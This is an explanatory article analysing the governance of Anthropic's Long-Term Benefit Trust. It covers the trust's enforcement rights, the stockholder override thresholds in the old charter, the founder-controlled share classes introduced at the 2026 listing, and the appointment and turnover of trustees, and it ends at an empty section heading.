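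### Who can take the trustees to court

The company and certain groups of long-standing stockholders can ask a court to make the trustees follow the trust's terms. Morley and colleagues did not say how large a stake those stockholders need or how long they must have held it, so their account does not show how many investors would have to act together.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* initially said that the right to enforce the trust's terms sounded like a straightforward way for the company or its stockholders to subvert the trust. In a later comment, its author reported that an independent person had called this right a normal feature of Delaware law that matters only if the trustees break the rules. The author had not verified this and remained somewhat suspicious, but the explanation fits Delaware's purpose trust statute. A right to enforce the trust's terms does not let the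 company or its stockholders tell the trustees whom to elect.

The purpose that the trustees must follow is broad and includes the company's pursuit of profit, which still leaves some room for abuse. One commenter asked whether the trustees had a positive duty to ensure that Anthropic made money. If they elected three directors who had all publicly called for an end to the development of advanced models, a group of investors could sue, arguing that the trustees had stopped balancing the company's different interests. The investors might well lose, but the prospect of unpaid legal work and months of litigation could make part-time trustees choose safer candidates. The size of this risk depended on the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published when the post appeared.

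If Anthropic broke its promises, for example by failing to give notice, the trustees could presumably sue as holders of the Class T stock or as parties to the agreement on information. Suing directors for neglecting the public benefit was harder because, before the listing, it required a 2% stake, and the trust's few Class T shares almost certainly fell short of that. So the trustees could remove a director they had elected if that director ignored the company's mission, but they probably could not sue without help from other stockholders.

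### An example: a model released too early

Suppose that it is 2025 and that the trust has filled all three of its seats. Anthropic plans to release a new model in two weeks, and the trustees think it needs another two months of safety testing. They could take these steps:

1. Ask for the test results. They can do this immediately, but how long they wait depends on the company.
2. Tell the chief executive and the board that the release should wait. This could happen on the same day. When it announced a new trustee, Anthropic described advising the board and leadership as part of the trust's work, and CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported in October 2026 that this included advice on major decisions involving AI risks. Nobody has to follow the advice.
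3. Persuade the three directors whom the trust elected. If they agree, they can outvote the other two at the next board meeting and tell management to postpone the release. In an emergency this might take only a few days.
4. If the directors disagree, remove them and elect others. The removal itself could be quick, but finding good replacements is likely to be much slower.
5. Wait for the new directors to study the evidence and vote. The trustees cannot tell them what to decide, and they might look at the tests and side with management.

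The outcome depends on whether the third step convinces the trust's directors. If it does, they can stop the release with time to spare. Otherwise, the public will probably be using the model long before their replacements join the board. Dismissing the directors before finding replacements would be worse, because the trust would have fewer votes on the board when it needed them. The trustees could improve their chances by keeping a list of people ready to serve, but they would do better to choose directors who share their concerns in the first place.

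The directors also know that the trustees can remove them, so a private warning might be enough to influence them. But the threat works only if a director wants to keep the seat and believes that the trustees would carry it out.

Earlier in the phase-in, when the trustees had appointed only one of the five directors, they would have needed two of the other four to agree with them to win a board vote. From July 2024, when they had filled two seats, they would have needed one of the other three.

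Some things were beyond the trustees' powers even after the phase-in. They could not:

- order the company to stop or delay a release
- dismiss the chief executive or any other employee
- write the company's testing rules or other policies
- remove the two directors whom other stockholders had elected

In December 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the trust could not remove the chief executive or the president, even after it had appointed three of the five directors. This is correct, but the board can replace a chief executive, and three directors elected by the trust would ordinarily be enough to do it. If the agreement with investors covered such a decision, the March 2025 charter would require them to get a fourth vote, or that of the investors' director. The chief executive could not use his tie-breaking vote to keep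 his job, since he would have a conflict of interest.

The spokesperson was speaking shortly after OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto who had talked with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine something similar happening at Anthropic. The charter makes this possible, because three directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking the trustees, and trustees who wanted him gone could elect directors who were likely to agree.

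## How could stockholders override the trust, and why did Anthropic allow it?

Under the charter in force before the listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could change or end the trust's powers. Stockholders could not vote out the trustees, because the trustees chose their own successors. Anthropic disclosed the override in 2023 without saying how large the majority had to be, which was one reason AI Lab Watch suggested that the trust might be powerless.

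### Three ways to change the trust

According to Morley and colleagues, the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the trust and the company all used the same procedures for any change that could materially alter the trust or its rights. Such a change needed the agreement of one of the following:

- the trustees and the stockholders
- the trustees and the directors, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board
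- a supermajority of the stockholders, with or without the trustees

Anthropic expected the trustees to take part in most changes, together with either the board or the stockholders.

The lawyers did not explain why the second procedure had an end date, but it was probably because trustees who could elect most of the directors would have had great influence over both sides of any agreement. Trustees who wanted longer terms or a wider right to information, for example, could have elected three directors who were willing to grant them. Once the trust was entitled to its third seat, the trustees could no longer make a material change without the stockholders, who could still act on their own.

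### Two reasons for the override

Anthropic's stated reason was that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting. That justifies having a way to amend the trust, but not one that leaves out the trustees. If everyone could see that one-year terms were too short, for example, the trustees could help fix the problem, and stockholders would need the override only if the trustees refused.

A company experimenting with its governance might reasonably plan for trustees who refuse to accept changes. Without the override, nobody outside the trust could replace the trustees if they became incompetent or fell under a competitor's influence. Even a founder who cared only about the mission might want some protection against this. But Anthropic gave the power to the stockholders, whose influence over the board the trust was meant to reduce, when it could have given it to a court or a panel of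 independent experts.

The lawyers explained the override as "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees" that "safeguards the interests of stockholders". Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, the Harvard scholars whose paper Fortune described, also considered the investors' power to end the trust a point in Anthropic's favor.

The two reasons lead to the same result if the trustees do their job badly, but not if they do it well at the stockholders' expense. Suppose that the trust's directors postpone a profitable model for a year because tests suggest that it could help someone make a biological weapon. The experiment has worked, so there is nothing to correct, but the stockholders have lost money and might want to use their safeguard. The charter's threshold for an override was the same in both cases, because it was based on votes and stockholders did not have to give reasons.

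Anthropic and its lawyers gave much the same explanation for making the override harder to use over time. They said the company would need to adjust the design less as it gained experience, and a firm commitment would matter more as its technology became more powerful. This explanation fits the first reason for the override better than the second. Stockholders have more to lose as a company becomes more valuable, so if the override existed only to protect them, there would be no reason to make it harder to use.

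### The numbers in the charter

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, made the exact figures widely available. It quoted the charter's definition of the "Transfer Approval Threshold", the vote stockholders needed to change the provisions on the trust. They could reach it through a general vote or through separate votes of three groups, including the founders. Both routes became harder one year after the Final Phase-In Date, which was when the trust gained the right to its third seat.

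| Route | At first | One year after the Final Phase-In Date |
|---|---|---|
| **General vote:** all stock with a general vote | At least 75% | At least 85% |
| **Founders' route** (all three groups must agree): | | |
| Voting common stock held by the founders | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |

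The Final Phase-In Date fell in November 2024, so the higher figures applied from November 2025. If Anthropic had raised money more slowly and the backstop date for the third seat had applied instead, the higher figures would not have taken effect until May 2028.

The general vote excluded the trust's own Class T stock, but this made almost no difference. Notice (2024), a data vendor that draws on corporate filings, listed 1,000 Class T shares and about 760 million other common shares. Both routes also excluded non-voting preferred stock. This mattered far more, because Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's largest investors, held no voting shares and so had no direct say in whether to override the trust.

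Anthropic had written in 2023 that the required supermajorities would "increase as the Trust's power phases in". Stein-Perlman thought this was "odd and misleading" if it referred to the figures in the charter, and he wondered whether it described the trust agreement instead. His complaint was fair, because the threshold stayed the same as the trust's entitlement rose from one seat to two and then three, and increased only once, a year later. If all the documents used the same procedures, as the lawyers wrote, the trust agreement probably had the same schedule.

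The trust's appointees did not form a board majority until April 2026, about five months after the threshold rose, so the year's delay gave stockholders no chance to watch a trust with a majority before they gave up the easier override. Anthropic had justified the increase by the experience it expected to gain, but the charter tied the increase to a date.

### What the founders' route means

The founders' route required the founders and the investors to act together against the trustees. Common stock that belonged to employees did not count. The phrase "stockholder override" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that outside investors could defeat the founders and the trustees combined.

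Until November 2025, this route required only three simple majorities. Because employees' shares were not counted, the winning side could hold less than half of the company's total votes. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of "sufficiently large supermajorities", and Stein-Perlman called the threshold during this period "pretty low".

The increase to 75% also gave individual founders more power. Financial Express reported that each of the seven co-founders held between 241 million and 245 million shares as of 30 September 2026. If their voting shares under the old charter were in similar proportions, any four founders could form a simple majority, but it would take six to reach 75%, since any five held less than 72%. Two founders could therefore have blocked this route after November 2025. The calculation is approximate because the reported figures include some stock options,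 and a separate voting agreement defined who counted as a founder.

The Series A investors had a separate vote that was out of proportion to their stake. Holders of a little over half of the Series A shares could always block the founders' route. According to Notice, the Series A investors held about 49 million of roughly 361 million preferred shares at the end of 2024. They had paid about $125 million for them, or around 1% of the money Notice counted Anthropic as having raised.

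These early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, as a reader commenting on *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* noted. They had backed a new research company, so they may have cared more about its mission than investors who bought shares in a successful business. If so, their separate vote gave the trust some protection. But early investors often want a veto to protect their own money, so the clause is weak evidence of Anthropic's reasons for including it.

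### An example with 100 votes

Stein-Perlman tried to work out how many votes each stockholder had but concluded that there was too little public information. Some Series C shares had votes and others did not, and he could not tell which investors held which kind. The thresholds are therefore easiest to explain with a hypothetical company.

Suppose the stock other than Class T carries 100 votes. The founders have 20, employees and other holders of common stock have 20, the Series A investors have 10, and later investors have 50. This example ignores the board for now.

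| Who supports the change | Votes in favor | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the investors | 60 | Fails | Fails |
| All the investors and employees | 80 | Succeeds | Fails |
| All the investors and founders | 80 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 11 founders' votes, 6 Series A votes and 26 later investors' votes | 43 | Succeeds | Fails |
| 15 founders' votes, 6 Series A votes and 38 later investors' votes | 59 | Succeeds | Succeeds |

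Under the later rules, a coalition with 59 votes can override the trust while one with 80 cannot, because the smaller coalition includes enough of the founders. The investors have 60% of the votes but cannot override the trust on their own under either the earlier or the later rules.

Opponents of a change have to block both routes. Before November 2025 they need 26 votes to block the general vote, and after it they need only 16. To block the founders' route under the later rules, they need any one of the following:

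- 6 of the founders' 20 votes
- 6 of the Series A investors' 10 votes
- 13 of the later investors' 50 votes

The founders can always block their own route, but their 20 votes are not enough to block the general vote before November 2025 unless holders of another six votes join them. After that date, the founders can prevent an override by themselves, and so can a single later investor with 16 votes. The employees also have 20 votes, but they can never prevent an override alone because their votes don't count in the founders' route.

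Anthropic's real founders may not have had enough votes to do the same. They owned about 10% of the company at the listing, and The Information reported that their stakes were small compared with those of other technology founders. Ten percent of the stock would carry more than 15% of the votes only if over a third of the stock had no vote. If the founders fell short of 15%, the other stockholders could in theory have reached the threshold against the founders' wishes, but only if nearly all of them, including the employees, agreed.

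New shares could also change the result. Stein-Perlman pointed out that it might matter how Anthropic could create or transfer voting power. Suppose the company in the example sells a new investor preferred stock with 50 votes, bringing the total to 150. The general vote now requires 128 votes, and everyone except the founders has 130, so the founders can no longer block it. The sale would not trigger the five-day notice rule, because the new investor has only a third of the votes.

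### Four directors out of five

Stein-Perlman found that changing the trust's provisions in the charter required the approval of at least 75% of the board, in addition to the threshold of stockholder votes. On a board of five, four directors had to agree, so any two could block a change.

This helped the trust more as it filled its seats. A single director elected by the trust could block an amendment only if another director joined, while two could block it together. Once the trust had filled three seats, an amendment could pass only if at least two of its own appointees voted for it. In the example, two of those directors could block an amendment even if all 100 shares were voted in favor.

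The trustees had no vote on the board, but they could replace a director who seemed likely to support an override. Even then, they could not be certain of blocking it, because the new director would owe duties to the company and its stockholders and might find it hard to defend a trust that almost every stockholder wanted to end. But the legal test for balancing decisions is lenient, so the director could refuse to support the override with fairly little legal risk.

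The stockholders could not have bypassed the board, because Delaware ordinarily requires a board resolution as well as a stockholder vote to amend a charter. For example, the charter of VISPIRI, an unrelated Delaware company, records a resolution in which the directors proposed the new text and declared it advisable.

A commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* asked how stockholders could call a vote on the Class T shares after the trust had appointed three directors, and suspected that the answer was in the bylaws, the company's internal rules. Bylaws can help stockholders call a meeting, but an amendment would still need a board resolution. Such a resolution normally requires a majority, so three directors elected by the trust could have blocked an amendment even without the 75% rule. That rule reduced the number needed to block one from three to two.

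The override was therefore most dangerous to the trust in its first year or so, when the trust had elected at most one director. Later it became much weaker than Anthropic's description suggested, at least as a way to change the charter. Anthropic and its lawyers both wrote that enough stockholders could act without the trustees, but neither mentioned that four of the five directors had to agree. They may have left out a detail, or they may have been thinking of changes to the trust agreement, which might not have needed the board's approval.

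### The conflict between Articles IV and IX

Stein-Perlman also noticed that two parts of the charter seemed to contradict each other. As he read Article IV, the Class T stock would exist until the trust chose to convert it, and Anthropic could not take away its holder's powers while it existed. Yet Article IX described how stockholders and directors could vote to change those powers. If that reading of Article IV was right, nobody could use the Article IX procedure without the trust's cooperation. He called his reading "crazy" and suspected he had misunderstood Article IV.

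The most likely explanation is that Article IV stopped stockholders from weakening the trust indirectly, while Article IX let them override it directly under strict conditions. Stein-Perlman had at first worried that Anthropic could leave the Class T stock alone but rewrite Article VIII, which covered the composition of the board, so that the stock no longer elected anyone. He concluded that Article IV prevented this. If Article IX was an exception to that protection, the two articles are consistent with each other and with the lawyers' statement that stockholders could act without the trustees' consent.

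However, Delaware's default rule on separate class votes raises a similar difficulty. Stockholders who wanted to take away the trust's seats would also seem to need the vote of the Class T stock, and so the trust's consent. The drafters could have dealt with this by writing a trust agreement that required the trustees to vote for any change that reached the threshold. It is unknown whether they did, because Anthropic had not published the agreement when Stein-Perlman examined the charter.

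The trust agreement might also have given stockholders an easier way to take control. If it let them change how the trust chose its trustees, they could put different people in charge of the Class T stock without changing the stock or the charter. The charter's 75% rule for the board and Delaware's rules on amending charters would not necessarily apply. Stein-Perlman expected most of the stockholders' power over the trust to come from this agreement.

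Such a change would also be harder to detect. A company has to file an amended charter with Delaware, where anyone can order a copy, but Stein-Perlman could not get the trust agreement that way. In the comments under *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, he asked Anthropic to promise to promptly announce certain major changes to the trust. He also asked it to publish the agreement, or at least to let an outsider he trusted read it in confidence and report any serious concerns. By then he tentatively thought the charter's voting thresholds were "super reasonable", but he could not judge the trust agreement because he had not seen it.

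## Who can overrule the trust since Anthropic's stock-market listing?

Outside investors cannot overrule the trust by themselves under the charter that took effect with Anthropic's listing in November 2026. The seven co-founders, acting through their own company, now control just over half of the votes on most stockholder matters. Zvi concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The old charter let a large enough majority of stockholders overrule it, and the easier way to do this required the founders to win over the investors.

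### How the founders gained a majority

While Anthropic was private, its leaders' shares carried no extra votes. In August 2026 the company was preparing to change this to help shield the founders from pressure by outside stockholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that in September the company was asking stockholders to approve the new structure. Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

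The board must have agreed as well, since Delaware ordinarily requires a board resolution before stockholders can amend a charter. Directors appointed by the trust had held a majority of the board since April, so they could have blocked the new structure, but they did not. If every director voted, at least one of the trust's appointees must have supported giving the founders control. The trust's directors may have considered outside investors a greater danger to the mission than the founders, or accepted founder control so that the company could go public.

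### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described the company's structure as "novel". The structure is unusual because it gave the founders control of general votes and someone else control of most board seats. Having more than one class of stock is common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cited figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class.

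| Class | Who holds it | Vote on general matters | Other rights | Economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One vote per share, up to 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on certain limited matters | No |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% | None | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer | Yes |
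| T | The trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |

Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an article on the final prospectus, explained that the number of votes the Class F share carries adjusts for each vote so that it always makes up 50.1% of the total. If the Class A shares carried 998 votes, for example, the Class F share would carry 1,002. If Anthropic then doubled the number of Class A shares, the Class F share would carry 2,004. The company can therefore sell any amount of new stock without weakening the founders' control.

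The same rule applies when Amazon or Google sells Class N shares. The buyer generally receives Class A shares, which reduces the other Class A holders' influence but not the founders'.

Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund received about 5% of the company, in the form of 846.8 million Class N shares. These shares have no vote, so they give whoever runs the fund no extra voting power.

The trust's Class T stock has no expiry date. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic combined every 1,000 Class T shares into one on 17 September, which left the trust with a single share. This did not change the trust's power, because the right to elect directors belongs to Class T as a whole, and the trust holds all of that stock.

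### Who directs the Class F share?

The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company called Founder LLC. Its members are the seven co-founders, but not Benjamin Mann.

Each founder has one vote on how the company should use its share, and a majority normally decides. Any four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1% of Anthropic's general votes, as Protos pointed out, though together they would own only about 6% of its stock. Dario Amodei cannot decide alone, so his position is weaker than Elon Musk's at SpaceX, where the recent public offering concentrated power in one person. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* made this comparison and noted that Anthropic's founders had stayed united for five years.

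As founders leave, fewer are needed for a majority. If five remain in Founder LLC, three can direct its vote, and if only three remain, two can. The arrangement spreads power among the founders at first, but two people could eventually control most of Anthropic's general vote. Some decisions require more than a majority of the founders, which might limit that control. Overruling the trust would be an obvious decision to include among them.

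Public investors have the most influence when the founders cannot reach a majority, because the Class F share then generally follows the Class A holders, provided that enough of them vote. For example, if six founders remain and split three to three over a proposal, while the Class A holders vote 60% in favor, the Class F share divides its votes in the same proportion and the proposal passes with 60% of the total.

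The founders can also vote their own Class A shares as they please. They own about 10% of the company, and many of the other shares have no general vote, so the founders' Class A shares should carry at least another 5% of the total vote. If all seven founders agree, they have about 55% of the vote or more.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. In an ordinary company they would lose most of their votes by doing this, but the Class F share does not depend on how much stock they own. Lichtenberg calculated that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the controlling vote. The pledge reduces the founders' financial interest in Anthropic, but at the offer price, a founder who kept a fifth of their shares would still have stock worth about $4 billion.

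### Four seats out of seven

The trust elects four of the seven directors. Class A and Class F stockholders elect the other three, but since the Class F share always has 50.1% of their combined vote, the founders can choose all three.

| Directors elected by | Old charter, after the phase-in | New charter |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | 3 of 5 | 4 of 7 |
| Investors with preferred stock | 1 | None |
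| General or common stockholders | 1 | 3, effectively chosen by the founders |

The trust's share of board seats fell from 60% to 57%, and its majority is still only one director. Outside investors lost more, because the old charter reserved a seat for them and the new one gives them no director they can elect on their own.

Because the trust's majority on the board is narrow, the founders can defeat it on a particular issue without changing the trust. If the trust's directors wanted to postpone a new model and the founders' three directors did not, the founders would need to persuade only one of the other four. The trustees could replace that director, but by then the model might already be public. The founders are well placed to persuade a director, since Dario Amodei runs the company and Daniela Amodei chairs the board.

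There is also some doubt about the fourth seat, which Zvi called "trickier" than the others. Anthropic was similarly cautious on the cover of its prospectus, where it wrote that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the company's directors.

If the trust must choose somebody with particular qualifications for the seat, it still has its majority. But if the founders or other stockholders have a say in who fills the seat, the trust fully controls only three of the seven seats, the same number as the founders, and the remaining director could decide any dispute between them. The trust would then have less power over the board than it had before the listing, when it could fill three of five seats without anybody's approval.

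### How the founders and employees can overrule the trust

Zvi's conclusion about the override implies that the founders need the employees' help, which the employees would presumably give through their Class E stock. Employees who own Class A shares can already vote on general matters, so there would be little point in giving them Class E stock unless it let them vote on something else, most likely changes to the trust.

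An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how much stock the employee has pledged to charity. Suppose one employee owns 100,000 shares and has pledged 80,000, a second owns 100,000 and has pledged 20,000, and a third owns 500,000 and has pledged none. Among the three, the first would have about 80% of the Class E votes, the second about 20%, and the third hardly any.

These rules favor employees who have given up the most personal wealth. Such employees have less financial reason than other stockholders to weaken the trust, and many probably joined Anthropic because of its mission. If the founders wanted to abandon that mission, these employees might be the hardest to persuade.

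But the employees are not as independent as the trustees. They work for the founders, who can influence their pay and promotion. Even employees who have pledged to give to charity have a reason to care about the share price, because a higher price means more money for the charity. For example, an employee who wants to pay for malaria nets could sincerely believe that a profitable launch would save lives.

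Employees may also side with their leaders out of loyalty. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. If Anthropic's trustees tried to force out Dario Amodei, the founders might easily win the employees' votes. Employees are probably a better check on founders who want to abandon the mission than on founders who believe they are defending it against the trustees.

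The trust's directors might also have a say. To amend the charter, the founders and employees would ordinarily need a board resolution under Delaware law, and the founders' three directors could pass one only with the vote of at least one of the trust's four. An amendment that removed the trust's seats would also seem to require the consent of the Class T stockholders, as it did under the old charter.

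Both obstacles might be avoidable. A charter can provide in advance that a particular vote will end a class's special rights, so the vote itself requires no amendment. Changing the trust agreement might also avoid both, as it might have before the listing. According to Libnanews, the Class T stock has its own conditions for amendment, so the ordinary voting rules are a poor guide to how an override would work. How easily the founders and employees could overrule the trust depends on whether those conditions give its directors or trustees a veto.

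On Zvi's reading, the new override almost reverses the founders' old route, which depended on investors and ignored the employees' stock. The founders now need the employees, and the investors do not seem to matter. Investors have less protection from the trustees than before, since they cannot start an override themselves and must depend on the founders and employees to do so.

### What can outside investors still do?

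Public investors could not remove the trust even if they all agreed. They have less than 49.9% of the general vote, because the founders own some of the Class A stock too. Anthropic said in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes or board elections.

Investors probably cannot prevent an override either. Ending the trust's right to elect directors would take no rights away from Class A stock, so its holders would have no obvious claim to a separate class vote.

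Anthropic told investors that the structure could hinder an unwanted merger, a tender offer or an attempt to vote out directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. A tender offer is a public offer to buy shares directly from stockholders, often to take over a company. Anthropic also acknowledged that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and the individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders.

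The founders are now protected from investors who want more caution as well as those who want higher profits. The Straits Times gave the example of Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. For years Meta had resisted stockholders who tried to raise the issue at its annual meetings. If Anthropic's founders became careless, worried stockholders could do no more than those at Meta did, and would have to hope that the trust's four directors intervened.

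### When founder control ends

The founders' extra votes can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The whole process takes about a year and a half, and if the share keeps its votes in the meantime, one or two people could control the general vote for most of that time. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

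Five of the seven founders would have to leave before this process began. Zvi expected the founders to keep control until well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates the "singularity", a point at which AI begins to advance too quickly for people to foresee the results. If he is right, the founders will still be in control during the extreme events the trust was designed for.

The Class E stock and the Class F share expire at the same time. If an override requires both classes, it becomes impossible once they expire, unless the charter gives the power to somebody else. The trustees would then be much harder to overrule, and they would still choose their own successors. This may be why Zvi thought the trust would "run" Anthropic once enough founders had left, although the directors and executives would still manage the company.

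The table shows who could elect the seven directors in different circumstances, assuming that the trust's seats would pass to the general stockholders if the trust lost its special rights.

| Class F share | Class T share | Trust elects | Founders can elect | Class A holders elect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | In force | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Ended | In force | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| In force | Ended | 0 | 7 | 0 |
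| Ended | Ended | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The founders would gain the most from ending the trust while they still held the Class F share, because they could then elect the entire board. On Zvi's reading, an override also can't happen without them. The requirement that employees consent is therefore one of the most important protections in the new structure, but it depends on people who work for the founders.

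After the Class F share ends, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms. According to a Reuters report republished by the broadcaster KSL, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, which for seven directors means two groups of two and one of three. Only one group will face election each year. If the trust had also lost its powers, an investor with most of the Class A votes would need to win at least two annual elections to control the board. Companies once commonly used staggered terms to discourage hostile takeovers, and Anthropic has long worried about its technology falling into the wrong hands.

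Staggered terms could also weaken the trust. Unless the charter exempts the trust's directors from Delaware's usual rule for staggered boards, the trustees could no longer dismiss a director simply because they had lost confidence in that person. They might have to wait up to three years for the director's term to end.

Anthropic also planned for the Class T stock disappearing or passing to someone with no commitment to the mission. Directors would still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". This gives some protection, but a new owner of the stock could choose directors who cared mostly about profit, and those directors could probably satisfy the lenient legal test for balancing decisions.

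### Why Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company

Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust can elect a majority of the company's directors. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from some of its governance requirements, including the requirement to have an independent committee for board nominations and corporate governance.

Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust's independence from management has thus helped the company give a top executive a role that usually goes to independent directors. The committee cannot take away the trust's right to elect four directors, so the effect on the trust may be small, but the seat gives the founders another way to influence how the board is run. Anthropic did not put a founder on its safety and risk committee. The members of that committee were Vas Narasimhan,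 whom the trust had appointed, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

### How Anthropic's reasons changed

Anthropic's 2023 argument for the trust relied on trustees having no financial stake in the company. Under the prospectus, the trust still elects a majority of the board, and trustees are still meant to be "financially disinterested". But Anthropic justified the founders' new power by describing them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

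The trustees are supposed to be reliable because they cannot profit from a bad decision. The founders own billions of dollars' worth of stock, so the case for trusting them depends instead on their character, knowledge and record. The argument from 2023 was that even honest people's good intentions may not survive bad incentives. It applies to the founders as much as to other stockholders, although the founders' pledges to charity weaken it.

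Anthropic's reasons for allowing changes to the trust have also changed. It first defended the stockholder override as a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong. In the prospectus, its plans for what might happen to the Class T stock and the board are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This newer reason applies indefinitely, since circumstances can always change, whereas an experiment can end.

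The old override gave investors an important part in correcting mistakes, which reassured them that the trustees could not ignore their interests. The new one, as Zvi describes it, relies on insiders. Anthropic told public investors that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests".

Some of this contrast comes from the purpose of each document. Anthropic published its 2023 explanation to persuade the public of the trust's merits, while a prospectus has to warn investors about what could go wrong. Anthropic may have worried about outside stockholders all along but had no reason to say so until it was about to have millions of them. But the voting rules also changed. The company had presented the trust in 2023 as its answer to the power of stockholders, and by 2026 it had decided that the founders also needed a majority of the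 general vote.

At the listing, Dario Amodei pledged not to give in to business or political pressure. The Class F share makes this promise easier to keep when the pressure comes from stockholders, who cannot vote him off the board while most of the founders support him. It does not protect him from pressure from governments, customers or suppliers. The National Law Review put Anthropic's contractual obligations at $895.4 billion. Anthropic needs enormous revenue to meet them, whoever controls its stock, and a founder worried about those bills could feel as much pressure as any investor to release a model early.

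## What have the trustees done since 2023?

The trustees' publicly visible work has mostly been appointments. By late October 2026, nine people had served on the trust, and it had elected four directors to Anthropic's board. Both kinds of appointment were slow. The trust had all five of its trustees only during 2023, and it filled each of its first three board seats eight to fifteen months after it could have.

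### Nine trustees in three years

In 2023 Anthropic listed the founding trustees' fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

| Trustee | Field | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | 2023 | Still serving in October 2026 |
| Kanika Bahl | Global development | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism | 2023 | January 2026 |
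| Jason Matheny | National security and policy | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | June 2025 | Still serving in October 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics | July 2026 | Still serving in October 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | October 2026 | Still serving in October 2026 |

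The two founding trustees who knew most about AI risk and national security were the first to leave. Matheny stepped down to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Christiano left to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Both had respectable reasons, since someone who helps a government decide how to treat AI companies should not also oversee one. But governments, research groups and rival companies all want the few people with this expertise, so a trust that recruits them should expect to lose some this way.

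The remaining trustees did not add anyone until June 2025, 18 months after Matheny left. They chose Fontaine, the head of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group. For 14 of those 18 months, the trust had only three members, each of whom also ran another organization.

Fontaine's appointment brought the number of trustees to four. It fell back to three in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that Cuéllar was joining and that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms, and returned to four when Bernanke joined in July. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company still planned to appoint a fifth trustee. But Cuéllar left within weeks. Stubbs filled one of the two vacancies on 21 October, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*.

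The trust had three trustees for about 22 of the 37 months between September 2023 and October 2026. If it decides by simple majority, two people could have settled a vote during those months. The three trustees worked part-time and had to find new trustees and new directors at the same time, though a small group can work well if its members are diligent.

### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar spent about six and a half months on the trust, then became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work and its relations with governments. According to Reuters' *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (2026), he reports to Daniela Amodei, and part of his job is to find common ground with the Trump administration, which had at times blacklisted Anthropic's AI that year.

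He is an obvious choice for such a job. He had been a justice of the California Supreme Court and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and had worked for three presidential administrations. It would be unfair to assume that he went easy on the company as a trustee.

However, his move exposes a gap in the trust's independence. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic repeated that trustees hold no equity and are paid only for their time and service. These rules keep trustees from profiting when the share price rises, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company would still have a reason to stay on good terms with management. Many institutions address this problem by requiring overseers to wait before joining the organization they oversaw. Anthropic said that Cuéllar "has stepped down from the Trust to join the company", so the trust either had no such waiting period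 or did not apply it to him.

Cuéllar was one of only three trustees when two new directors joined the board in February and April 2026, giving the trust its majority. The search for the February director probably began before he arrived, since that appointment came just over three weeks after his own.

Bernanke's role raises a milder version of the same question. Anthropic said he would offer insight on its economic research and other work. A trustee who works with the company's researchers will learn more than one who reads a summary every few months, but he may also find it harder to criticize research he helped shape.

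### Four directors, and how long they took

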